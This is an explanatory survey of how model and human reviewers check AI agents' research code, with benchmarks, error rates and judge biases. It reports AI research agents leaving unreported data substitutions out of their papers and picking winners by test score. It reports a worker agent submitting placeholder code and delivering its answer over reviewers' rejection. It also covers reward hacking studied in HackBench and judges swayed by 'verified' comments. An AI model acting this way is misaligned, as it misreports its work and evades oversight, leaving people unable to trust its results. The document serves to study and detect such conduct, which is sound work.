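> parent score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A branch of a rubric for the bicycle-hire task might have three leaves:

| Leaf | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
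| The model receives the time of day | 3 | 0 |
| The script trains on earlier months and tests on later ones | 2 | 1 |
| The script reports the average error in bicycles per hour | 1 | 1 |

The branch scores (3 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 6, or 50%. If this branch has a weight of 1 and the only other branch has a weight of 4 and a perfect score, the submission gets 90%, even though the model lacks its most important input. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics do not record exactly which requirements depend on which others. A reviewer who uses a rubric to accept or reject work should therefore mark some items as essential and reject any submission that fails one, whatever its average.

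Each leaf is used to check whether the code appears to implement a step correctly, whether that step ran, or whether the results agree with the paper's. For the last two kinds of check, the researchers reran each submission on a fresh machine. If the code were correct, the results would follow, but the researchers considered it infeasible to establish correctness fully by reading alone.

PaperBench used a model, o3-mini, to judge each leaf of its rubrics (a single pass-or-fail requirement) separately, because grading by hand took tens of hours per paper. It tested this judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones on attempts to replicate five papers. The measure of agreement was F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. The judge scored 0.83 overall and 0.94 on results, but 0.72 on the leaves about code, where random verdicts would score 0.45. Those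 code leaves are the closest match to semantic review, so the overall score overstates how well the judge did at it.

Scores were also higher when graders did not check the results. An agent using OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on the rubric items for code alone and 24.4% on the full rubric. Across papers, the two scores were only weakly correlated (0.48).

### What has replaced the 2025 figures

In the main 2025 test, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. People still cite that score, but the model is now several generations old. Newer benchmarks have tested later models on different papers with different scoring rules, so their results can't be compared with the 21.0% to show a trend.

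*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,491 claims from 30 machine-learning papers and uses a model judge to check whether agents' code implements each one, without running the code. Models proposed the claims, and people rejected about 17% of them, for instance because a detail belonged to an earlier method that the paper only cited. A claim scores 1 if the code implements it faithfully, 0.75 if there is a minor deviation, 0.5 if a material step is missing, 0.25 if another approach replaces the core of the method, and 0 if the code lacks or contradicts it. The best-performing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a system designed for reproducing papers, averaged 0.301.

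People agreed with the judge, GPT-5.5, on about 87% of 200 sampled claims. They were checking scores it had already given, which may have raised the agreement. Most disagreements were over whether a method was incomplete (0.5) or had lost its core (0.25).

All 12 combinations of model and system did best on numerical settings and worst on the experimental protocol, which covers datasets, baselines and metrics. Hu and colleagues explain that an agent can copy a number directly but has to make several correct decisions to get a baseline or an evaluation procedure right. The protocol is a good place for a reviewer with limited time to start, because a mistake there can invalidate every score that follows.

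*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce papers in other sciences. It has 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, and uses the same kind of weighted average. GPT-5.6 Sol judges the items that need scientific interpretation, and only evidence from a fresh run counts. The best agent, using GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59.1% but scored above 90% on only 13 tasks, which means few of its reproductions were close to complete.

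### Unit tests and a reference solution

When a correct program already exists, the reviewer can compare new code with it directly. For the 28 tasks in *LMR-BENCH*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed functions from the published code of 23 language-modelling papers and had models write them again. Unit tests, with about three cases per task, checked the new functions' output. Separately, a model judge compared each new function with the original, and people also graded the new functions.

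| Model | Passed the tests | Judge: fully correct | People: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 of 28 | 5 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 28 | 2 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 of 28 | 7 | 10 |
| o4-mini as an agent | 10 of 28 | 10 | 11 |

The judge accepted only 2 of GPT-4.1's functions, although 12 passed the tests. Yan and colleagues attribute such gaps to the judge's bias toward code that resembles the original, which can lead it to reject correct alternatives. When the judge and a person directly contradicted each other, the person had nearly always accepted the function.

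The tests can still be wrong, because three cases can miss an error and the judge was also asked to consider unusual inputs that the tests may not have covered. People erred in the other direction, sometimes accepting an unfamiliar solution with wrong output because it looked plausible. The models in this study are old, so the pass rates are weak evidence about current agents.

Reference solutions will remain difficult to judge against as models improve, because they contain many choices that the paper left open. The original function may use a loop where the new one uses a single matrix operation, and both can be faithful to the paper. A judge that treats every such choice as a requirement makes much the same mistake as the agents in Dude that read too much into a vague sentence. It helps to give the judge a list of what the paper specifies along with the reference code, and to use tests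 to check whether two differently written functions return the same values.

### Faithful code and an inadequate plan

If the plan for the staircase light is to train the plain linear classifier, an agent that follows the plan exactly will satisfy every item in a rubric based on it. Dude would have nothing to report in either direction, because the fault is in the plan.

Benchmarks built on published papers largely avoid this problem because the method is already known to produce a certain result, which the rubric can include. An agent's plan for a new experiment has no known result to match, so the reviewer has to judge the plan itself, for example by asking whether the model can form the pattern that the task suggests.

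Departing from an inadequate plan may improve the work. If the agent notices that the classifier needs the product column and adds it, a reviewer comparing the code with the plan would report the extra column as a mismatch. The reviewer would be right, because anyone following the written description would get a much worse result. The agent should then correct the description and leave the code alone.

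## What the reviewer is shown

A reviewer needs both the code and the plan to compare them, but many reviewers don't get both. Conference reviewers usually get a paper, sometimes with code, and a pipeline may pass on only the agent's summary and a score. A report on the data helped models predict which of two solutions would perform better. Evidence matters even more when the reviewer is looking for faults, because an agent's written account may leave out the step that went wrong.

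### A task that no model had seen

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI scientist systems, which take a research project from hypothesis to finished paper without human help. They chose Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, both open source, and looked for four faults:

- Inappropriate benchmark selection: testing a method on datasets that make it look good.
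- Data leakage: letting test data influence training.
- Metric misuse: reporting whichever measure gives the better result.
- Post-hoc selection: trying several versions on the test data and reporting the winner.

The language models inside these systems might have memorised results on any well-known dataset, so Luo and colleagues invented a task. The system has to classify sequences of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. Sequences are accepted if they satisfy a hidden rule, which might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. Because the researchers controlled the rule and the data, they knew what an honest result should look like.

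In a test of benchmark selection, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 had to choose four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, listed under random five-letter names with the best known accuracy next to each. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it took the first four on the list, whatever the order. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when it could see the best known accuracies, making 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not see them.

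To test for metric misuse, the researchers defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to sequences with many shapes, the other to sequences with many colours. They corrupted some test labels so that one version came out lower. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 consistently reported the higher number. When the instructions listed the shape version first, Agent Laboratory reported only that version in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. When the colour version came first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither version in 16 of 40 runs and gave something else, such as the training loss. These choices look arbitrary rather than slanted towards the higher number, but a reader who sees only the reported number cannot tell whether they were.

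### Scores above the ceiling

To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. This set the noise ceiling at 80% or 70%, so a score clearly above it would suggest leakage.

In 20 runs of each system, they found no case of training on test data, but some scores still exceeded the ceiling. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs and 97% in a fourth. Its instructions included a script for loading the full dataset, yet in these four runs and one other it used a small sample or generated its own data. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run, scoring 71% against a ceiling of 70%. In another run it generated synthetic data, according to its logs to speed up the work.

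Agent Laboratory's two papers did not mention the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted it too. The researchers had told each system that the ceiling was the best known accuracy, so the four highest scores appeared to beat the previous best by 20 to 30 points. A reader without the logs would have had reason to doubt such a large gain but could not have found its cause.

### Choosing the winner by its test score

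Each system runs several candidate experiments, and a scoring step decides which to develop or report. To see what influenced this choice, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects with five candidates each. In every project, the candidates ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. The researchers then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A scoring step that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

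| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory: original | Agent Laboratory: reversed | The AI Scientist v2: original | The AI Scientist v2: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores about half the time, because that candidate now had the best test score. The customer script had the same fault in its last line, where a reader could see it, but here the fault is in the surrounding system. The winning script may split its data correctly and evaluate its model once, so a reviewer who reads only that script and the paper cannot know that the system rejected four other candidates. To find out, the reviewer needs the run record, which is the full log of the system's commands,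 outputs and stated reasoning.

### Detecting the faults with and without the record

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the extra evidence helps. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a yes-or-no verdict with an explanation. In one condition, the model received the task description, the finished paper and a list of signs to look for. In the other, it also received the run record and the code.

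| Fault | Accuracy: paper alone | Accuracy: paper, record and code | Faults caught with everything | False alarms with everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

The reviewer did no better than chance when shown only the paper. Adding the record and the code improved leakage detection most, probably because the code shows exactly how a script divides its data. Even with the full history of attempts, the reviewer missed post-hoc selection in a third of cases, more often than any other fault. The researchers added both at once, so these figures do not show how much the record and the code each contributed.

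Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted many of those cases by hand. For leakage, they describe changing the code and altering the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, it showed no sign of the fault, and no one reading it alone could have beaten chance. The 51% would then be due more to what the papers left out than to any weakness in the model. A newer model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025, would probably make better use of the logs and code, but it still could not detect a fault from a paper that shows no sign of it.

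Even when shown everything, a reviewer is only 74% accurate, which is too low to reject work unaided. Half of the test projects had the fault. If only 10 projects in 100 had it, a reviewer with the same error rates would flag about 8 projects correctly and 27 wrongly. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper.

### A leak that the paper itself reveals

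The case study *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) seems to contradict this result. Varga gave six models a 2021 paper by Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi on recognising body gestures from drone video, which reported 99% test accuracy on ten gestures. Liu and Szirányi collected their data from six members of their laboratory and used 90% of it for training and 10% for testing. They did not mention keeping each person's data on one side of the split. The same people, and probably neighbouring frames of the same video, therefore appeared on both sides. A gesture-recognition model could score well by learning how those six people move, yet fail to recognise the gestures of a stranger who needs rescuing.

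The six models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3, had only the published paper to review. All of them concluded that the procedure had leakage and identified the split as the cause.

A careful reader of the publication, however, can infer this fault from the number of people, the description of the split and the near-perfect score. Luo and colleagues' systems omitted the equivalent facts when they swapped a dataset or discarded four candidates. Varga also directed the models to the problem by asking in the prompt whether the procedure was free of leakage and telling them to examine the split, the learning curves and the table of misclassified gestures.

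The case study also has no sound paper for comparison, so a reviewer that reported leakage in every paper would have passed. False alarms are a real risk when the prompt names the fault. Luo and colleagues' reviewer, given only the papers, reported leakage in 56% of the projects that had none.

The models were less reliable than their agreement suggests. Liu and Szirányi wrote that they kept the version of the network with the highest test accuracy, which means they used the test data to select it. Only one of the six models, GLM-5, reported this second leak, although a single sentence of the paper discloses it. Reading a paper can therefore expose a flawed design that the paper describes, but a review that finds no flaw is only weak evidence that the paper describes none.

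### Reviewers that look for their own evidence

A reviewer can search the project directly instead of receiving a fixed set of material. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. A typical requirement is that the program saves its images at a certain resolution in a certain folder. Three coding systems, all using GPT-4o, attempted the tasks. Three experts independently judged every requirement, then debated their differences until they agreed, which took 86.5 hours in all.

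The researchers compared two automatic judges with the experts' consensus. One was a plain language model. The other was an agent that takes several steps for each requirement:

1. It maps the project's files and how they depend on one another.
2. It locates the files that the requirement concerns.
3. It opens them, whether they contain code, images or documents.
4. It searches the run record, if it has one, for relevant passages.
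5. It decides whether the project meets the requirement.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the experts. The last column is a trivial baseline, calculated from the share of requirements that the experts found unmet.

| System under review | Plain judge: no run record | Plain judge: run record | Agent judge: no run record | Agent judge: run record | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
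| MetaGPT | 84% | 69% | 89% | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65% | 72% | 84% | 87% | 55% |
| OpenHands | 60% | 71% | 90% | 90% | 57% |

Without the run record, the plain judge did little better on OpenHands than a rule that rejects everything. The judge passed 11% of the requirements, while the experts passed 43%. A judge that finds no proof of success seems to mark the requirement as unmet, so missing evidence can cause false rejections as well as false acceptances.

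Adding the run record helped the plain judge on two systems but made it worse than the trivial baseline on MetaGPT, where it passed more requirements than the experts did. MetaGPT saved less than one code file per task on average, so the judge may have accepted work that was described in the record but never saved to a file.

Zhuge and colleagues also built up the agent judge one component at a time and tested it on OpenHands. Agreement rose from 65% to 76% with the map of files, to 82% when the judge could open the files, and to 90% when it could locate the relevant ones. Searching the run record did not raise agreement further for this system. The researchers dropped a component that stored earlier verdicts because one mistake led to others. The full evaluation cost about $31 and took two hours, compared with $30 and 11 minutes for the plain judge.

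These models are now old, but an agent that opens files can still find things that a score doesn't show. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an agent built benchmarks for testing other agents, and a model judge inspected each version. Agents score close to 100% on a benchmark whose files give away the answers, just as they do on one whose questions are too easy. In one run, the main test model scored 100 on each of the first three versions, but the judge failed the first on all five of its criteria and the third on only two. In another case, the agent cited a textbook chapter as its source, but the judge found that the saved file was a copy of a university website's home page.

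No matter how thoroughly Zhuge and colleagues' judge searches, it checks only whether a project meets its stated requirements, so it would pass a faithful implementation of an inadequate plan, as a rubric would.

### When the agent prepares the evidence

A pipeline can also give its reviewers a standard package. *CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyses climate model output. A worker agent searches the scientific literature, downloads data and runs its own code. It then sends two AI reviewers from different developers the task description, the reasons for its method, the complete code, the figures and a set of runtime statistics.

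The system automatically records statistics whenever code runs, including the minimum, mean and maximum of the results and the dimensions of each array. These can expose faults that are hard to see in the code. An average sea temperature of 290, for instance, would suggest that a script had confused kelvin with degrees Celsius.

In one analysis, the worker ranked ten climate models by how well they reproduced the strength of El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. It compared simulated and observed variability period by period. But these simulations are not meant to reproduce the timing of real events, so a good model could rank poorly just because its strong periods came in different decades. After the review, the worker compared the overall distributions instead, and the ranking changed. The original code did what the worker intended, so a reviewer had to know what the comparison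 was for to recognise that the metric was unsuitable.

This arrangement is weak because the worker prepares most of the package. In an analysis of rainfall, it submitted a few import lines and a comment in which it claimed that the code had produced the figures. Both reviewers rejected this placeholder, but the worker delivered its final answer anyway. The real analysis had run earlier in the session, so the published numbers were computed, but neither reviewer had seen the code behind them. The system could prevent this by copying the code from its execution log, as it already does with the statistics.

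The worker also has instructions to reject any objection that the statistics contradict, which is meant to protect sound work from mistaken criticism. But when both reviewers made the same false claim, the worker sometimes accepted it and changed correct code. Pantiukhin and colleagues describe seven analyses and do not measure how often the reviewers were right, so the design is better evidence of what a package should contain than of how much it helps.

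### One command in a million characters

A reviewer who is given the whole run record doesn't have to rely on what the agent selects, but the record can be enormous. Li and colleagues built HackBench, released in October 2026, to test whether models can find reward hacking in such records. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. In HackBench, it includes inventing results, interfering with the evaluation, using held-out answers, leaving out unfavourable runs and substituting an easier task.

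The benchmark has 169 records of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks. The median record is more than a million characters long, about as long as two novels, and contains 264 commands. The median number of offending commands per record is one, but some records have many more, up to 383.

Only 41 of the records contain hacks that agents committed on their own. To find candidates, GPT-5.6 Sol read other records in eight parts each, and people checked what it reported. The researchers made the other 128 by altering real records:

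1. They took the record of a real run and chose a kind of hack.
2. GLM-5.2 inserted commands that would carry it out.
3. GLM-5.2 then changed any later output that those commands would have affected, so that the record remained consistent.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked the result, and people settled their disagreements.

Eight models then read the records with every command numbered, and had to list the numbers of the offending ones. Li and colleagues scored each list with F1, whose formula is:

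> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a record has one offending command and the reviewer lists it along with one non-offending command, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. If the reviewer lists only the non-offending command, all three are zero.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
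| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

Opus 5's F1 of 64.9 is lower than both its precision and its recall. This would be impossible for a single record, but the researchers calculated all three figures for each record and then averaged them. Suppose a reviewer has 100% precision and 20% recall on one record, and the reverse on another. Its average precision and recall are both 60%, but its F1 is 33% on each record, so its average F1 is also 33%. Opus 5's F1 reflects similar gaps between precision and recall on individual records, which can't be seen in the separate averages.

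Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had helped to check the planted hacks, yet each scored only slightly above 50 when it had to find the offending commands itself. GPT-5 showed a similar gap with mismatches between papers and code. GLM-5.2 came last, although it had written the planted hacks. Length probably explains part of the difficulty, as it did for those mismatches. The reviewer must also understand the task, because a command that selects some of the results may be ordinary data cleaning in one project and a way to hide failures in another.

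Every record in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a reviewer would flag an honest run. Its precision figures do count innocent commands that a model listed, but only in runs that contained a hack. A reviewer that reports a hack in every run would therefore never be wrong about whether one exists. In practice, most records may be clean, since agents in Li and colleagues' preliminary experiments rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly forbade it. A team that wants to use such a reviewer also needs to test it on honest runs and count how many it flags.

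When the researchers screened for natural cases, they read each record in parts. This makes each passage shorter but can separate the steps of a hack that extends across the run. Some hacks are easier to catch by rescoring the finished model on held-out data that the agent could not reach than by reading the record.

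## Errors and biases of model reviewers

Model reviewers sometimes fail even when they have all the evidence, and the length of the run record is only part of the reason. They also misjudge programs of a dozen lines that can be judged from the task description and code alone. In some experiments they reject a large share of sound code, and in others they approve almost everything.

### Finding faults in correct code

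Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested models on more than 700 short programming exercises from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each exercise came with a description, a correct function and a buggy version of it. A model read the description and one of the two versions and had to say, without running the code, whether it met the requirement. Of the three prompts tested, one asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the full prompt asked the model to explain any rejection and write a corrected function.

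The table shows the results on HumanEval.

| Model | Sound code rejected: verdict only | Sound code rejected: with explanation | Sound code rejected: full prompt | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | Faulty code accepted: full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% | 9% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% | 2% | 1% |
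| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% | 17% | 6% |

Asking for an explanation had mixed effects, but the full prompt raised false rejections for all five models on all three collections. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on HumanEval fell from 86% to 63%. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%, because half of the programs were sound. On MBPP, the full prompt removed nearly all of GPT-4o's 19 false acceptances but raised its false rejections from 184 to 451, or about 14 more sound programs rejected for each extra bug caught.

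Both longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation came too late to change it. These results therefore don't show that reasoning makes a reviewer worse. DeepSeek became more accurate when it reasoned before choosing between two solutions. The full prompt also asked for reasons and a fix only when the answer was no, which may bias a model toward that answer.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48%, the model claimed that the algorithm was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, it cited a requirement that the description did not contain. It alleged a boundary mistake, such as `<` where the code needed `≤`, in 13%, and misread the description in 12%. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Jin and Chen suggest making the reviewer quote the requirement that the code violates and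 give an input that produces a wrong output. They acknowledge that some descriptions allow more than one behaviour, so a few of the "false" rejections may be defensible.

Model reviewers can also be right to reject a program but misdiagnose the bug. Under the full prompt, when models rightly rejected a faulty program, they identified the right symptom in at least 91% of cases, but the right kind of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and collection. In one example, a loop that counts the digits of a number stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The reviewer correctly predicted wrong results but blamed missing logic, so an agent that followed its advice might have added code when it only had to change one value. GPT-4o compared the explanations with the known bugs, so these percentages also depend on a model's judgement.

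The models' explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts. This happened in 61 cases with GPT-4o, and in 93% of those it rejected code that its explanation described as correct. It happened in 147 cases with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and in 88% of those the model accepted code while describing a defect. A pipeline that records only the yes-or-no verdict will miss these contradictions.

### Running the reviewer's own fix

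A reviewer that rejects a program and supplies a corrected version has made a claim that a computer can check. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original and the correction on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the description:

- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the correction was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to an acceptance.
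- If the original passes and the correction fails, the filter also accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the correction passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the reviewer gets up to two more rounds with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

Averaged over the five models, false rejections under the full prompt fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose slightly in most cases. On QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow, they rose by 2.5 percentage points for four of the five models.

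The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the filter used the benchmark's own tests, and anyone with good tests can accept the sound functions without asking a model. Machine-learning scripts seldom come with such tests. The nearest equivalent is to run the reviewer's proposed change and see whether it affects the score, but a difference in score is harder to interpret than a failed test.

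These rates also come from old models reviewing functions far shorter than a training script. The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. A team should not assume that its own reviewer rejects a quarter or three-quarters of sound code, but it can easily check whether changing the prompt changes the rate.

### Approving almost everything

*Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports the opposite error. In the study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. They approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

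A judge can have high accuracy and still approve most invalid feedback. Suppose 90% of the feedback is valid, and a judge approves 96% of the valid feedback and 75% of the invalid feedback. It will be right 89% of the time, slightly less than the 90% it would get by approving everything.

A majority vote hardly helps when most judges share the fault. If 14 judges with these rates made their errors independently, a majority would reject about 1% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting whatever at least four of them flagged would remove about 48% of it, along with 0.2% of the valid feedback. Real judges share many errors, so the gain will differ, but AICET also found that a "minority veto" of four worked better than a majority vote. When the judges were used to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, the largest error was 14.8% with majority voting and 2.8% with the veto.

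Their most accurate method measures each judge's bias and corrects for it. If v is the true share of valid feedback, a is the share of valid feedback that the judge approves and b is the share of invalid feedback that it approves, then:

> share approved = v × a + (1 − v) × b

A judge that approves 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback will approve 93.9% of a batch in which 90% is valid. Working backwards from the approved share gives a valid share of (0.939 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or 90%. Because the denominator is only 0.21, an error of 2 points in the approved share becomes an error of nearly 10 points in the estimate, so the method needs accurate values for both approval rates. AICET fitted the judges' biases with a regression on five sets of human-labelled feedback, which took about 200 hours of work, and reduced the worst error to 1.2%. This corrects the average for a whole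 batch but doesn't identify which individual submissions the judge was wrong to approve.

The judges in that study assessed written comments about code, but models can be too lenient with code itself. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues asked eight models to judge 2,686 Java and Python functions against a description alone. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, accepted half of the incorrect functions as correct. The researchers used tests to establish which functions were correct. They first dropped 59 exercises whose reference solution failed its own tests and 27 whose tests an empty or dummy function could pass. Otherwise, they would have counted some correct verdicts as errors.

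### How both errors can come from the same kind of model

A reviewer's errors depend on how well it can tell sound work from faulty work and how readily it rejects work it doubts. The gap between its approval rates for sound and faulty work roughly measures how well it tells them apart. A reviewer that approves everything or rejects everything has a gap of zero.

| Reviewer and material | Sound work approved | Faulty work approved | Gap |
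|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on HumanEval, verdict only | 74% | 2% | 71 points |
| GPT-4o on HumanEval, full prompt | 27% | 0% | 27 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on student feedback | 84% | 47% | 37 points |
| Typical judge on student feedback | 96% | 75% | 21 points |

The full prompt seems mainly to have lowered GPT-4o's threshold for rejecting code. The model was already accepting almost no faulty code, so extra strictness could only make it reject more sound code. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved the smallest share of valid feedback of the 14 judges, but it distinguished valid from invalid feedback better than the typical judge.

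The material under review probably affects a model reviewer's errors as much as the prompt does. Many of Jin and Chen's bugs are small changes to a correct function, such as a wrong operator, and a model that knows the usual solution may notice the difference. The incorrect functions in Crupi and colleagues' study include models' own failed attempts, which may follow consistently from a misunderstanding of the task. Invalid feedback on a student's program can also read well, and a judge has to work out the real bug before it can see that the feedback is wrong. An agent's choice of an unsuitable model is more like these last two cases, because the code is internally consistent and nothing looks out of place. This is a conjecture, because no study here varied the prompt and the material together.

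A model reviewer that catches every planted bug may also reject most sound code. A team therefore needs to measure both how often the reviewer misses bugs and how often it rejects sound code, using the prompt it will use in practice and work like its own.

### Comments, names and claims of authority

A reviewer should give the same verdict on two programs that do the same thing. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested this with correct and incorrect solutions to 200 tasks in each of several programming languages. The researchers made six kinds of change that should not affect the verdict, such as renaming variables or adding a comment. Models were generally more likely to accept code, whether or not it worked, when it had longer variable names, comments asserting that it was correct, or statements that an expert had written it. Attributing the code to someone without authority or misleadingly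 describing the task generally made them less likely to accept it.

The wording around the code also affects model reviewers' decisions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), researchers added cues to the prompts of models that judged generated code, repaired code and tests. The cues concerned, for example, the candidates' order, their length or the authority behind them. Two small Qwen models, one general and one specialised in code, changed their decisions in nearly the same way. GPT-based judges also changed theirs, but less uniformly. The judges were often highly accurate without the cues, so a good benchmark score does not rule out this weakness.

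These biases are a particular risk when reviewing agents' work because agents tend to write tidy code with confident comments. A comment such as "split verified, no leakage" may only repeat the plan, without any intent to deceive, but a reviewer can mistake it for evidence.

A simple way to check whether a model reviewer is relying on comments and variable names is to remove the comments, give the variables neutral names and ask for a second verdict. If the verdict changes, the reviewer was relying on them. The reviewer should still see the original code as well, because a comment can state what the code was meant to do, and the reviewer needs that to notice when the code does something else.

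### Preference for a model's own work

Self-preference means that a model judges its own output more favourably than equally good output from elsewhere. It is hard to measure because one must first establish that the outputs are equally good. For example, GPT-6 Astra had written about half of the papers that passed its own integrity review. It may have favoured them, or they may have been better.

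Separating these explanations requires an independent measure of quality. Crupi and colleagues used tests to determine which functions were correct, and had each model judge functions written by itself, by the other models and by people. If, hypothetically, a model accepted 40% of its own faulty functions but 25% of other models' faulty functions, a difference in the share of faulty functions could not explain the gap. The faults in its own functions might still be harder to spot, so the researcher should check whether other judges also miss them more often.

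Model reviewers' bias towards their own ideas may depend on what they are asked to judge. Models that predicted the results of machine-learning experiments showed almost no such bias, but forecasting a number depends less on taste than grading quality does.

Even an impartial model can be a poor reviewer of its own code. If it wrote a faulty script because it misunderstood the task, it may repeat the misunderstanding when it reviews the script. Using a different model as the reviewer helps with favouritism, and also with this problem if the two models don't share the misunderstanding.

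### Current models on ordinary software

The best recent figures come from GitHub, whose Copilot service reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, introduced the company's benchmark for such reviewers, built from representative pull requests. GitHub then used it to design a service that combines several model reviewers. Its post of 30 November, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), explains the reasoning. If a reviewer has probability p of finding a particular bug, the chance that at least one of n independent reviewers finds it is:

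> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each review independently has a 60% chance of finding a bug, two reviews find it 84% of the time and three find it 94% of the time. But if a model always finds the same six bugs in ten and always misses the other four, running it again adds nothing. GitHub saw diminishing returns after the third run of the same model, and some bugs remained hard for a given model to find however many times it ran. At $3 per pull request, a combination of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 found 66.2% of ReviewBench's critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the better single model.

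More reviewers also produce more false alarms. GitHub's cheapest tier drops any finding that too few reviewers reported, while the other tiers have an agent check and merge the findings. In GitHub's example, three models review a change to a file that looks up products. Two of them notice that renaming a product leaves the old name in temporary storage. One claims that a missing product will crash the program, although another file handles that case. Requiring at least two models to report a finding removes the false claim and keeps the real bug, but requiring all three would discard both.

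| Tier | Reviewers | Precision | Recall | Findings per review | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 × GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 57% | 1.24 | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 × GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 61% | 1.14 | $1.18 |
| Max | 4 × GPT-6.1 Sol, 2 × Claude Opus 5.5, 2 × GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 67% | 2.01 | $7.90 |

The figures in the table come from live use, not from ReviewBench. GitHub designed Lite and Balanced in experiments on 1.4 million pull requests, but tested Max on about 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft. Part of the difference between tiers may therefore come from the code they reviewed. At the rates in the table, Max produces about one wrong finding for every two reviews, and Balanced one for every three or four.

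True recall is probably lower than the table suggests. GitHub estimated it by comparing Copilot's findings with issues that other agents or people had raised, so a bug that nobody noticed does not count as missed. The choice of reference list can also change the result substantially. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used issues that human reviewers had flagged in 350 pull requests, and eight frontier models found only 15% to 31% of them. Those models saw only the changed lines, and the study of Microsoft's teams found that human review comments cover much besides bugs.

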